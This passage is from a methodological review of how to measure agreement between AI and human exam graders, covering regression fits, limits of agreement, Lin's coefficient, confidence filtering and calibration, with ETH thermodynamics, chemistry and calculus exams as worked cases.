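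*Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) makes the same case for grading, arguing that limits of agreement show whether AI and human scores are interchangeable in practice. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to grade a handwritten midterm, worth 20 marks, in a computer-graphics course he taught, and graded 20 of the papers himself. The correlation was 0.97, but the AI gave 0.68 marks more on average, and the limits of agreement ran from 0.66 marks below his score to 2.01 above it. An extra two marks out of 20 could easily change a student's grade, and the correlation does not reveal this risk. The limits are also imprecise because they are based on only 20 papers. By Bland and Altman's formula, the 95% confidence interval for the upper limit runs from about 1.5 to 2.6 marks.

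Random variation in either grader's scores sets a minimum width for the limits of agreement. In the chemistry exam, two runs of the same AI on the same student's work would differ by at most 5.3 points out of 60 in 95% of cases. Even if the TA were flawless, the limits for a single run would therefore be at least 3.8 points either side of the average difference. Cvengros and Kortemeyer calculate that averaging five runs would reduce the 5.3 points to 2.4.

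Limits of agreement assume that differences are normally distributed, but grading differences are often far from normal. For the calculus quizzes at Irvine, the mean gap of −0.40 and standard deviation of 1.12 give limits of −2.6 and +1.8 points, but Yu and colleagues report a distribution with a sharp peak at zero and a few large gaps. Percentiles of the actual differences would describe it better. The method also assumes that the differences are similar across the range of scores, but a nearly blank or nearly perfect exam leaves little room for error.

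To check this, Bland and Altman plot each difference against the average of the two measurements. They warn against using either measurement alone as the horizontal axis, because the difference is then related to that axis by construction. Regressing A − T on T gives a slope of exactly b − 1, with the same dilution as before. Pathak and colleagues plotted the difference against the human score, but cautioned readers not to conclude from the slope that the AI was better or worse for strong students. Using the average is safer, but the trend is then flat only if s<sub>A</sub> = s<sub>T</sub>, so an AI that is merely noisier than the TAs will appear to stretch the scale.

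The mean difference and the mean absolute error are simpler still, and together they separate over-credit from under-credit:

average over-credit = (mean absolute error + mean difference) / 2

average under-credit = (mean absolute error − mean difference) / 2

AlGhamdi reports a mean absolute error of 0.85 marks, which splits into 0.77 marks of over-credit and 0.09 of under-credit per paper. About 90% of the disagreement was in the students' favour. On the chemistry exam, the mean absolute error per part was 0.21 points and the mean difference was −0.08, so under-credit was more than twice as large as over-credit. These averages don't depend on how varied the class is, but they don't show which students gain or lose.

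Lin (1989), in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility*, proposed a single number for agreement with the identity line. The coefficient has the same formula as QWK on evenly spaced scores. It equals 1 − (mean squared difference) / (s<sub>A</sub>² + s<sub>T</sub>² + (mean(A) − mean(T))²), so a shift in the mean, a difference in spread and scatter all lower it. Lin also argued against a common alternative, testing whether the slope differs significantly from 1 and the offset from 0. As R-bloggers' *Concordance Correlation Coefficient* summarises the objection, the test can reject a method that agrees almost perfectly, because tiny deviations become significant when there is little scatter, and it becomes less likely to reject a method as the scatter grows. An AI could therefore pass because its grades are erratic, which should not count as agreement. Analla (1998),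 in *Model validation through the linear regression fit to actual versus predicted values*, also rejected the test and recommended the mean squared error.

For the invented AIs, the measures compare as follows (the absolute errors assume normally distributed scores):

| What the AI does | R² | Lin's coefficient | Mean difference | Mean absolute error | Limits of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
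| Adds 3 points | 1.00 | 0.96 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 to 3.0 |
| Compresses | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0 | 1.6 | −3.9 to 3.9 |
| Stretches | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0 | 1.6 | −3.9 to 3.9 |
| Gives half | 1.00 | 0.29 | −15 | 15.0 | −24.8 to −5.2 |
| Correlation of 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0 | 3.6 | −8.8 to 8.8 |

Lin's coefficient falls below 1 when the AI halves every score, while R² stays at 1. But it shares R²'s weakness of depending on the spread of scores in the class. If the AI gives every student 3 points more than the TA, the coefficient is 0.96 when the TA scores have a standard deviation of 10, but 0.85 when it is 5. The coefficient also doesn't show that the error is a uniform surplus, which an examiner could remove by subtracting 3 points from every score.

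Compression and stretching give the same mean difference, absolute error and limits of agreement, and nearly the same Lin's coefficient. Only the slope and offset, or a plot, show whether the weak or the strong students are gaining. This is a good reason to keep the regression, as long as readers can also calculate the alternatives. Researchers need to publish both means, both standard deviations and the correlation, which are enough to calculate everything in the table except the mean absolute error. The calculus paper omits the standard deviations, so readers can calculate the regression in both directions but not the limits of agreement.

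## One thermodynamics exam scored by three successive AI systems

The calculus exam yielded one regression line for one AI system, but the ETH thermodynamics exam has several because researchers had three successive AI systems score the same handwritten scripts. Kortemeyer brought the results together in November 2026. Agreement with the TAs was poor for the first two systems and far better for the third, although it gave students almost two points more than the TAs did.

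### The scripts and the systems

Of the 434 students who took the exam, 252 agreed to take part in the research. They wrote on their own paper with permanent pens, scribbled out their mistakes and filled 3,041 pages. Kortemeyer labels each system by the year in which its study appeared:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the handwriting | Mathpix, with GPT-4V for diagrams | GPT-4o | GPT-6 Astra, directly from the PDF |
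| Scoring | GPT-4-32k | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-6 Astra |
| Student work in one request | One problem, as text | One problem, as text | The whole exam, as a PDF |
| Guidance | Worked solution and points per part | Rubric items for one part, without a worked solution | Questions, worked solutions, rubric and a list of 95 criteria |
| Credit | Any share of a part's points | Any percentage of an item | All or nothing on each criterion |
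| Scoring runs | Average of ten | Average of ten | One |

The labels make the intervals between the three systems look more even than they were. The first study used tools that predate the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, and Kortemeyer and Nöhl submitted the second study in October 2024. The first two systems were only a few months apart, and the third came about two years later.

All three studies also included a way to refer doubtful work to a human grader. The figures below cover all the work, with none referred.

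### A derivation, a diagram and a calculation

Kortemeyer chose three parts of the exam to compare closely, using only students with scores from all three systems (252 for two of the parts, 251 for the other). In part 1(b), worth 2.5 points, students derive the mean temperature of a coolant that warms as it absorbs heat. In part 2(a), worth 8 points, they draw a temperature-entropy diagram of the process inside an aircraft engine. In part 3(a), worth 5.5 points, they calculate the pressure and mass of a gas under a piston.

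The last column below is the AI score that the regression line gives for a student with full marks from the TAs.

| Part | System | Offset | Slope | R² | Fitted AI score at full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation (2.5 points) | 2024 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 1.6 |
| | 2025 | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 1.1 |
| | 2026 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 2.5 |
| Diagram (8 points) | 2024 | 1.74 | 0.06 | 0.003 | 2.2 |
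| | 2025 | 1.75 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 5.3 |
| | 2026 | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 7.6 |
| Calculation (5.5 points) | 2024 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 3.5 |
| | 2025 | −1.05 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 3.1 |
| | 2026 | 1.11 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 5.4 |

In 2024, the AI's scores for the diagram were almost unrelated to the TAs' scores. The AI gave about 1.7 points to a student who got none from the TAs, and about 2.2 to a student who got all 8.

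The scoring model, GPT-4-32k, worked only from text, so GPT-4V had to describe every drawing in words. Kortemeyer and colleagues reproduce one description in which GPT-4V suggested that the axis marked S might stand for distance and that the other might show intensity. GPT-4V also misdescribed the instructors' diagram, turning steps in which entropy should increase into vertical lines, along which entropy stays constant. GPT-4-32k therefore compared one faulty description with another. Averaging ten runs could not correct these errors, because all ten used the same text.

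GPT-4o recognised the axes of the same student's drawing as temperature and entropy, but its descriptions raised R² only to 0.08. R² reached 0.80 only with a system that received the drawings themselves.

As with the calculus exam, the offset and slope also give rough estimates of the share of points the AI awarded among those the TAs withheld and among those they gave. For the diagram, these shares were 22% and 27% in 2024, so the AI hardly distinguished between unearned and earned points. They were 22% and 66% in 2025, and 6% and 95% in 2026.

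The calculation shows why all three regression figures matter. Between 2025 and 2026, R² rose from 0.17 to 0.74 and the slope barely changed, but the offset moved from −1.05 to +1.11. This raised the fitted AI score by about 2.2 points at every TA score, on a part worth 5.5 points. The 2025 system gave too little credit at all scores, while the 2026 system gave too much to students with fewer than about 4.9 points from the TAs and slightly too little to those above. By the same rough calculation as for the diagram, the 2026 system awarded 20% of the points that the TAs withheld and missed only 2% of those they gave.

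The two slopes are nearly equal by coincidence. In 2025 the correlation was 0.41 and the standard deviation of the AI scores was 1.8 times that of the TA scores. In 2026 the correlation was 0.86 and the ratio of standard deviations was 0.9. The slope is the correlation multiplied by this ratio, so it was close to 0.77 both times, even though only the 2025 scores were mostly noise.

The fitted line has an offset of −1.05 and falls below zero for TA scores under about 1.4. The AI could not give negative points, so the AI scores of students in that range must have been higher than the line predicts.

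### Exam totals

For the whole exam, the regressions give the following results. The last three columns show the fitted AI total minus the TA total for a weak student, a student at the pass mark of 26, and a strong student. (The points for the 18 parts add up to 69.5, which is the maximum in the 2026 analysis, although the earlier papers give 65.)

| System | Offset | Slope | R² | At 10 points | At 26 points | At 50 points |
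|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | −0.42 | 0.70 | 0.46 | −3.4 | −8.1 | −15.2 |
| 2025, initial rubric | −0.05 | 0.54 | 0.48 | −4.7 | −12.1 | −23.3 |
| 2025, final rubric | 1.44 | 0.48 | 0.43 | −3.8 | −12.1 | −24.6 |
| 2026 | 1.85 | 0.997 | 0.94 | +1.8 | +1.8 | +1.7 |

The 2024 and 2025 systems had similar R² values, but the 2025 system was much harsher, taking more than 23 points off a TA score of 50. The 2024 regression line helps explain why that system failed so many students whom the TAs had passed. Even with the system's lower pass mark of 24, a student needed about 35 points from the TAs to have a fitted AI score of 24.

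The 2026 system has the opposite fault, but a much milder one. It over-credits everyone by nearly the same amount, from 1.85 points at the bottom of the scale to about 1.7 at the top. If the university had used these scores and kept the pass mark at 26, it would in effect have lowered the mark to about 24.2 on the TAs' scale.

The regressions for the four problems indicate where the extra points come from. For a student with half marks on every problem, the fitted surplus is about 0.7 points on the reactor, 0.3 on the aircraft engine, 0.5 on the piston and 0.1 on freeze-drying. The calculation in part 3(a) could account for nearly all of the piston surplus. The R² values for the four problems range from 0.86 to 0.93, all below the value for the total, as expected when some errors cancel in the sum.

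The two-point surplus is uniform only on average, and some students gained more than others. With an R² of 0.94, the standard deviation of the scatter around the line is a quarter of that of the AI totals. Kortemeyer does not report the standard deviation of the totals, but if it was 10 points, about one student in twenty would be 5 or more points away from the line, which matters more than the surplus for students near the pass mark.

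The surplus may also differ between weak and strong students. Errors in the TA grades flatten the regression line. If the TAs and the AI made equally large errors, the true slope would be about 1.03, and the surplus would grow by about 1.5 points as the true score rose from 10 to 60.

The surplus also doesn't prove that the AI was too generous, because no one regraded the disputed items for this comparison. Blank cells in the TAs' grading sheets counted as zero, so any points a TA forgot to enter would make the AI look lenient. The AI also had explicit instructions to give credit for correct work that builds on an earlier error, and the TAs may have applied that rule more strictly.

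### Refining the rubric by statistics

The 2025 system has more than one line because Kortemeyer and Nöhl tried to improve its rubric. When TAs grade an exam, they often reword a criterion after seeing how students actually answered. Kortemeyer and Nöhl wanted to know whether statistics could identify the criteria that needed rewording, without any reference to the TAs' grades. They looked for three warning signs:

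- **Unstable scores:** the AI's credit for an item varied a lot over the ten runs, which might mean that the wording was vague.
- **Odd item statistics:** an item looked extremely hard, or strong students were less likely than weak ones to get credit for it. These estimates came from item response theory, which models a student's chance of success on an item from the student's ability and the item's properties.
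- **Odd correlations:** credit on an item was out of line with credit on related items.

The diagram items had unstable scores, two items on the aircraft engine favoured weak students, and the AI had given nobody credit on one freeze-drying item. The researchers rewrote these and several other items, had the AI regrade the affected parts, and then did a second round. This fixed some of the outliers, but new ones appeared in parts of the exam they had not changed, and the researchers stopped there.

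They did not compare the results with the TAs' grades until then. Over the two rounds, the slope fell from 0.54 to 0.48 and R² from 0.475 to 0.435. The decline is small enough that it could be chance, but there was no sign of improvement. Kortemeyer and Nöhl rejected their hypothesis.

The statistics also failed to reveal copying errors. Two of the four rubric items for the derivation contained mistakes from transcribing the sample solution, such as a stray formatting command inside a formula. Two other items gave credit for a correct explanation without stating what it was. The printed rubric contains further errors that the paper does not discuss. One item gives a formula for entropy that uses internal energies instead of entropies. Another, in the calculation of part 3(a), labels a pressure difference as T₆, a temperature from a different problem. Kortemeyer and Nöhl suspect that the AI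 could compensate for such errors because it also had the text of the problem. They recommend that people proofread the rubric carefully.

All three warning signs come from the AI's own scores, so they can miss a criterion that the AI misapplies the same way every time.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, found a similar limit with AI judges of news summaries. They had an AI rewrite the rubric clauses on which five AI judges disagreed most. The judges' agreement with each other rose by 0.07 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure for several raters, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. Neither kind of agreement clearly improved on two other datasets, of medical conversations and chatbot dialogue.

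Refinement works better when it draws on human scores. In *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise*, Harada, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) showed AI models where their essay scores differed from human ones and had the models revise the rubric. On new essays, QWK rose for four of five models on one dataset and for two of five on another. The largest gain was 0.47. The method needed 200 essays that people had already scored.

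Pathak and colleagues did something similar by hand for the Physics Olympiad, where one question also asked for a diagram of temperature against entropy. The rubric gave half a point for the correct shape but did not describe the curvature, and GPT-5.5 often awarded the half point for curves that bent the wrong way. After they spelled out the required shape, it stopped doing so in the cases they had identified. On a quantum-mechanics question, a more explicit rubric raised exact agreement from 15% to 45%. But they tested the new wording on the same scripts that had prompted it, so the gains on new scripts could be smaller.

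### What changed besides the model

All three systems graded the same scripts, so the rise in agreement cannot be due to an easier exam, a stronger class or more blank answers, which are easy to grade.

Chance is also an unlikely explanation. Kortemeyer gives no confidence intervals, but approximate ones can be calculated with standard formulas. For the diagram, the 95% interval for R² runs from about 0.03 to 0.15 in 2025 and from 0.75 to 0.84 in 2026. Some of the smaller differences are less certain. The 2025 slope for the calculation could be from about 0.55 to 0.97, so it may have changed more than the table suggests.

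It is much harder to say how much of the improvement is due to a better model, because the input, the rubric, the instructions and the partial-credit rules all changed at the same time, as Kortemeyer acknowledges.

The change of input probably made a large difference. When Yu and colleagues tested transcription on 171 difficult handwritten solutions, 55% of Mathpix's transcripts were good enough for grading, compared with 84% of GPT-4.1-mini's. This would seriously handicap any grader that relied on Mathpix. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) also found that models graded handwriting better when they read it directly than when they relied on a transcript. But it linked grading errors on imperfect solutions more closely to weak reasoning than to misread handwriting, so reading the handwriting better might not have been enough on its own.

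Changing the instructions alone can shift the offset. Pathak and colleagues used the same model in both grading rounds, but its average over-credit on written reasoning fell from 13.3% to 4.3% of the available points after they revised the instructions. The 2.2-point jump on the thermodynamics calculation may therefore be due as much to the wording of the prompt as to the model. Some of the improvement on the derivation may come from using a rubric without the 2025 copying errors.

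The 2026 system gave either full credit or none on each item, as the TAs nearly always did. The 2025 system averaged percentages over ten runs, so an item that it credited fully in seven runs and not at all in three earned 70%. Such averaging pulls scores towards the middle and can lower the slope. It also reduces random variation, which should have helped the older systems, but the 2026 system reached a higher R² with a single run.

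Finally, GPT-6 Astra's training data may have included the exam. OpenAI's developer documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026. By then, the two earlier papers, which describe the problems and much of the rubric, had been public for well over a year. Training on this material could improve the model's grading, because models seem to grade better when they can solve the problem themselves. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) found that models were much more likely to locate the first error in a solution if they had solved the same problem correctly.

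The advantage was probably small, since GPT-6 Astra received the full worked solutions with every script. Remembering the exam would not reveal what a particular student had written. The student scripts are confidential apart from a few published excerpts, although the 2024 paper prints one student's solution to the reactor problem and the TAs' points for every item. Kortemeyer cannot rule out an effect and suggests testing the system on new exams.

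## Grading only the answers the AI is confident about

The fits in the previous section include every AI grade, even those for which the AI had recommended a human check. In practice, an examiner could keep only some of the AI's grades and have a TA grade the rest. Machine-learning researchers call this selective prediction. Coverage is the share of grading decisions left to the AI. Readers need to know the coverage to interpret every other measure, because high agreement means much less if the AI graded only the easiest tenth of the work.

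The twenty invented items from the first section show what selection can do. With a correctness threshold of 50%, the AI marked 11 items correct and 9 incorrect. Suppose the examiner keeps the 11 "correct" verdicts and a TA grades the other 9:

| | AI grades everything | AI keeps its "correct" verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 55% |
| Over-credits in the final grades | 2 | 2 |
| Under-credits in the final grades | 3 | 0 |
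| Final points minus TA's points | −1 | +2 |

The number of errors falls from five to two, but none of the over-credits has gone. Grading that was slightly harsh has become lenient.

### How a filter chooses

A filter has to work without the TAs' grades, since in real use nobody has graded the exam yet. The ETH studies tried several kinds of evidence.

The 2024 thermodynamics system scored everything ten times, so the researchers could use the spread of the scores to measure confidence. The filter described earlier kept an exam only if the standard deviations of its scores added up to less than 10 points. It dropped 40 of the 252 exams but raised R² only from 0.46 to 0.49. The spread could not reveal a misread diagram, because all ten runs used the same transcript.

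Kortemeyer and Nöhl instead asked whether a grade fitted the student's other results. They again used item response theory, in which a student's chance of success on an item is

p = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(θ − b)])

where θ is the student's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance rises with ability. Software estimates all three from the AI's grades. The uncertainty of a grade is the distance between p and the share of credit that the AI gave, and the examiner sets a limit on it. For an invented item with b = 1 and a = 1.5, a limit of 0.5 works like this:

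| Student | Expected credit | If the AI gives full credit | If the AI gives nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (θ = 2) | 0.82 | Uncertainty 0.18: keep | Uncertainty 0.82: human |
| Weak (θ = −1) | 0.05 | Uncertainty 0.95: human | Uncertainty 0.05: keep |

If the AI wrongly denies both students credit, a TA will check only the strong student's answer. The weak student loses the point because the rest of the exam went badly, which is hard to defend to that student.

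The method can catch real grading errors. In the calculus exam, Kortemeyer and colleagues describe an otherwise strong student who made a sign error at the start of a problem. The TA gave credit for the later steps that followed correctly from it, but GPT-5 did not, and the student got one point instead of two. The filter's model had predicted higher scores for this student, so the filter rejected four grades in a row.

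A mistake the AI makes for the whole class is much harder to catch, because the expectations come from the AI's own grades. Kortemeyer and Nöhl found "surprisingly high certainty" for the aircraft-engine diagram in the thermodynamics exam, even though the AI's scores for it had an R² of 0.08 with the TAs' scores.

A simpler filter keeps a grade only if the AI gave at least a certain share of the credit, because in earlier studies the AI had wrongly denied credit more often than it had wrongly given it. In the chemistry exam, this cut-off only determined which grades to keep, and the kept grades could still be partial. Kortemeyer and Nöhl instead used a correctness threshold that turned every partial grade into full credit or none, and a separate, optional rule that then sent all "incorrect" verdicts to a human.

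For the 2026 thermodynamics grading, Kortemeyer used GPT-6 Astra's own recommendations for review as the filter. The model could flag illegible writing, conflicting final answers, missing pages or an unclear rubric. Kortemeyer removed the whole problem part if the model raised a concern about one criterion, and the whole exam if the concern could not be tied to a part. The model applied its own opaque standard, and a flag is either present or absent, so an examiner can't make the filter stricter or looser by moving a threshold.

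### The results at different levels of coverage

The fits below compare the AI's and the TAs' points on the retained work only:

| Exam | What the AI keeps | Coverage | Offset | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamics 2024 | Exams with a small spread | 84% | −0.9 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Thermodynamics 2025 | Uncertainty below 0.5 | 80% | 3.6 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| | The same, but only "correct" verdicts | 50% | 3.4 | 1.04 | 0.91 |
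| | Only full credit, uncertainty below 0.9 | 21% | 0.4 | 1.06 | 0.96 |
| Thermodynamics 2026 | Parts without a review flag | 62.8% | 1.2 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Calculus 2025 | Uncertainty up to 0.3 | 81% | about 0 | 1.02 | 0.89 |
| | Uncertainty up to 0.2, only "correct" verdicts | about 30% | about 0.4 | 1.03 | 0.95 |

In the 2025 thermodynamics study, the uncertainty limit was 0.5 both times, so the rise in R² from 0.72 to 0.91 came entirely from dropping the "incorrect" verdicts. Kortemeyer and Nöhl found that changing this limit over a wide range made little difference. The highest R² they could reach was 0.98, with the AI grading only 3% of the items.

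The offsets of 3.4 and 3.6 points partly reflect a generous credit rule. Both settings used a correctness threshold of 10%, so an item that the AI gave 15% of the credit counted as fully correct. With a threshold of 100%, the offset fell to 0.4. These fits therefore differ from the unfiltered ones in how they award points as well as in which work they include.

For the calculus exam, the researchers considered only the stricter setting good enough for real use. GPT-5 seldom gave partial credit there, so any cut-off above zero mainly removed the items it had marked wrong. The item-response model also had little useful data, because the analysis included only 18 rubric items and several were too easy or too hard to tell students apart.

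The 2026 system did better than the 2025 system did at its 50% setting, despite having higher coverage, and even its unfiltered grades had an R² of 0.94. Kortemeyer counted 85 rubric items for each of the 252 exams, or 21,420 decisions, of which the AI kept 13,453 (63%). This count gives a half-point item the same weight as a one-point item. Coverage was lowest, at 45.7%, for the aircraft-engine problem, which included a diagram, and filtering raised its R² from 0.86 to 0.97. Coverage for the other three problems was between 64% and 72%.

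Flagging decisions for human review reduced the scatter between AI and TA grades much more than it reduced the AI's leniency. Before filtering, the AI gave an average of 1.7 to 1.9 points more than the TAs. On the unflagged work, the fitted excess is at least 1.2 points. Flagging therefore sent 37% of the decisions to a human but removed at most about 36% of the excess, roughly the same as picking decisions at random would. An examiner who wants to correct the AI's leniency would also have to check some unflagged work.

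### When only "correct" verdicts remain

If the AI keeps only its "correct" verdicts, the retained work contains no true negatives and no false negatives. On that work, the AI scores the same as the grader in the earlier example that passes everyone. Recall is 1 however many correct answers the AI failed to recognise, accuracy equals precision, and specificity and MCC are 0. The AI can still be useful, because it had to choose which answers to credit, but researchers need the full set of answers to measure that choice. In the invented example, the AI credited 9 of the 12 answers that the TA had marked correct. This 75% is more useful than the recall of 1 on the retained verdicts, because it shows what share of the correct answers needed no human grader.

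In every remaining error, the AI awarded points that the TAs withheld, and the regression lines show how large the effect can be. For a student to whom the TAs gave 15 points on the retained thermodynamics items, the fitted AI score at 50% coverage is 19.0, so the TAs withheld about a fifth of the points that the AI awarded. At 21% coverage, the fitted score is 16.3, and the share is about a twelfth. Readers who saw only the R² values of 0.91 and 0.96 would probably expect far fewer wrong awards.

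### How filtering can raise R² by itself

After filtering, students differ in how much of their work remains, and someone with more retained work can collect more points from both graders. Kortemeyer illustrates the problem with an extreme case. The AI keeps only items to which it gave full credit, all worth one point, and the TAs credit exactly half of them in every exam. For three students it could look like this:

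| | Retained items | AI's points | TAs' points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Student B | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Student C | 30 | 30 | 15 |

Half of the awards are wrong, yet R² is 1. The slope of 2 shows the error here, but not which items the graders disagreed on.

The effect doesn't require such a neat pattern. Suppose the TAs agree with each award with probability p, independently of the student and the item. If the number of retained items per student has mean m and variance V, the AI's points also have variance V. The TAs' points have variance p²V + p(1 − p)m, and the covariance is pV. This gives

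R² = pV / [pV + (1 − p)m]

With an average of 40 retained items and a standard deviation of 12, the results are:

| Share of awards that the TAs agree with | R² |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.78 |
| 70% | 0.89 |
| 80% | 0.94 |
| 90% | 0.97 |

R² could be 0.91 even if the TAs rejected about a quarter of the awards. If every student had the same number of retained items, the AI's points would all be equal and R² would be undefined.

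The 2026 filter is less prone to this problem because it keeps or drops whole parts, including the items that the AI marked wrong. But the amount of retained work still varies between students, and two had none left. Opposite errors within a part can also cancel. Fitting each problem part separately would be a better test, because all students whose work on that part remains could earn the same maximum. Kortemeyer reports filtered fits only for whole problems and the exam total. Reporting the average absolute difference per retained part would also help.

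### What the cut-off did in the chemistry exam

Cvengros and Kortemeyer give the most detailed account of what a filter does to both kinds of error. The table shows their results for several cut-offs, with a calculated last column that relates over-credits to all parts of the exam:

| Minimum credit from the AI | Coverage | Under-credit | Under-credit of more than 0.25 points | Over-credit | Mean absolute error | Mean difference | Over-credits per 100 parts in the exam |
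|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 24% | 15% | 14% | 0.21 | −0.08 | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 21% | 12% | 24% | 0.22 | 0.00 | 14 |
| 30% | 52% | 18% | 10% | 24% | 0.21 | +0.04 | 12 |
| 50% | 47% | 11% | 6% | 25% | 0.18 | +0.08 | 12 |
| 60% | 36% | 6% | 3% | 26% | 0.16 | +0.11 | 9 |
| 70% | 33% | 4% | 1% | 23% | 0.14 | +0.12 | 8 |
| 80% | 28% | 1% | 0% | 22% | 0.13 | +0.12 | 6 |
| 100% | 27% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0.12 | +0.12 | 5 |

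(Under-credit and over-credit are shares of the accepted parts. The errors and differences are in points per accepted part.)

With a 10% cut-off, over-credit rises from 14% to 24% of the accepted parts, although the filter adds no errors. A grade of zero can't be too generous, so removing the zeros keeps every over-credit while reducing the number of accepted parts. The number of over-credits per 100 exam parts falls only when the cut-off is high enough to exclude more substantial partial credit.

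At the strictest setting, every error favoured the students, so the mean absolute error equals the mean difference. The AI still gave too many points on one in five accepted parts, by an average of 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6 points, which is more than two steps on the quarter-point scale. Even so, R² for the students' accepted points was about 0.98.

The filter also reverses the AI's effect on students' totals. Without it, the AI gave about 3.7 fewer points than the TAs did over the 46 parts. If the AI's grades counted only when it gave full marks, and the TAs graded everything else as before, the average total would be about 0.27 × 46 × 0.12 = 1.5 points higher than under TA grading alone. With a 50% cut-off, it would be about 1.7 points higher.

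Cvengros and Kortemeyer expect most instructors to choose an intermediate cut-off such as 50%. This is slightly too low to meet the limit they suggest, which is 1% to 5% for under-credit of more than a quarter point. The lowest cut-off in the table that meets it is 60%, at which the AI would grade 36% of the parts.

The filter looks less useful when judged by exact agreement than by R². Exact agreement was 0.65 with the 50% cut-off and 0.64 for all parts. On multiple-choice questions it fell from 0.69 to 0.57, which suggests that many of the low scores removed by the filter had been right. Macro F1 for the long-answer question dropped from 0.68 to 0.40, even though 230 of its 296 answers remained and exact agreement rose slightly. Few low scores were left, so a handful of answers strongly affected the macro-average.

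Cvengros and Kortemeyer also tried the item-response filter. With a limit of 0.5, it kept 85% of the parts and improved the regression, but exact agreement stayed at 0.64. Another option was to leave all drawing and graphing questions to humans from the start. This is easy to explain to students and does not depend on how well a student did elsewhere.

### Parts on which the AI gave nothing

The 2025 thermodynamics study excluded the parts to which the AI gave no credit, although the TAs had given some credit on 43% of them. If an examiner did the same on a real exam, students would lose points for work the AI had failed to read or understand, and no confidence filter would catch the mistake because those parts would already have been excluded.

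The exclusion also makes coverage look higher. Suppose an exam has 1,000 grading decisions, 300 of them in parts where the AI gave no points. If the AI keeps half of the other 700, its coverage is 50% by the 2025 method but 35% of the whole exam. Someone still has to check those 300, even if only to confirm that the pages are blank. Kortemeyer could not reconstruct how many decisions the 2025 study had left out, so we cannot convert that study's coverage to the 2026 definition, which counts every part.

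The chemistry results point to the same risk. The 10% cut-off removed 41% of the parts and about half of the under-credits. Based on the rounded figures in the table, the TAs gave more credit than the AI on roughly 28% of the removed parts. A very low AI score is therefore not a reliable sign that an answer is blank. The examiner needs a separate check for blank pages, and a human should grade any removed parts that aren't blank.

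### Are the confidence scores calibrated?

None of the ETH filters gives a calibrated probability that a grade is right, meaning one that matches how often grades given that probability agree with the human grades. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the grades into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of grades in it.

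Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, tested seven openly available models on yes/no grading of science and chemistry answers. They compared three measures of confidence: the confidence the model stated on a scale from 1 to 10, the share of five runs that agreed, and the probability the model assigned to the word "yes" or "no". The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.166 for stated confidence, 0.229 for agreement between runs and 0.235 for word probabilities.

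Agreement between runs was a poor measure of confidence because the models were so consistent. All five runs agreed on 89.5% of the grades. Based on the published distribution, agreement averaged about 97%, but the majority verdict was right only about 74% of the time. This gap of 23 percentage points accounts for nearly all of the calibration error. The models repeated their mistakes across runs, much like the 2024 thermodynamics system.

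Filtering by confidence also requires wrong grades to have lower confidence than right ones. This is usually measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right grade has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A useless confidence score has an AUC of 0.5. Across the datasets and model sizes, the average AUC was between 0.57 and 0.64 for stated confidence and between 0.54 and 0.58 for agreement between runs. When at most 5% of the retained grades could be wrong, the best combination of model and method covered 19.5% of the answers. The models had between 4 and 120 billion parameters and were much weaker than GPT-6 Astra, so Astra's coverage could well be higher, but the study provides no evidence on that.

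Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, ranked the three sources differently using one of the same models, GPT-OSS-20B. Agreement between runs had the lowest ECE, 0.029, compared with 0.051 for stated confidence. But unlike Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, they had first adjusted the scores using human grades for a tenth of the answers. Such an adjustment can remove general overconfidence, which was the main problem with agreement between runs. In the worst bin, the adjusted score was still off by 28 percentage points.

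Cong and colleagues got better results by adding information about the answers. They grouped answers with similar wording and measured how often human graders had given different marks within each group. A classifier combined that measure with answer length and the three confidence scores. Accuracy was 0.704 over all answers and about 0.90 on the 60% with the highest confidence.

These figures imply that the AI was right on only about 41% of the answers it passed to humans. That is worse than chance for a yes/no decision, so reversing those verdicts would have improved the grading. The classifier had learned from human grades, so it was in effect a second grader. That may be a good use of a few hundred graded answers, but it is different from the AI detecting its own errors.

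Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026), in *CHiL(L)Grader*, adjusted confidence by temperature scaling. The model produces a score for each possible grade, and the researchers divide all the scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. A T above 1 makes the model less confident, and a T below 1 makes it more confident. They chose the T with the lowest ECE on answers that humans had graded:

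| Answers | Best T | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-mining course | 0.34 | 0.270 | 0.094 |
| School science | 1.17 | 0.089 | 0.084 |
| Engineering courses | 1.82 | 0.097 | 0.046 |

The paper describes such models as heavily overconfident, with a confidence near 0.99 even for wrong grades. Yet the best T for the data-mining course was well below 1, which means the confidence scores there needed to be raised. A correction that works in one course could make the scores less accurate in another, so each course needs some human grades of its own to check it.

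Temperature scaling never changes which grade has the highest probability. For a yes/no decision, it also keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so at a given coverage the same answers go to a human. Calibration helps an examiner choose a sensible threshold, but it doesn't make the filter better at finding errors.

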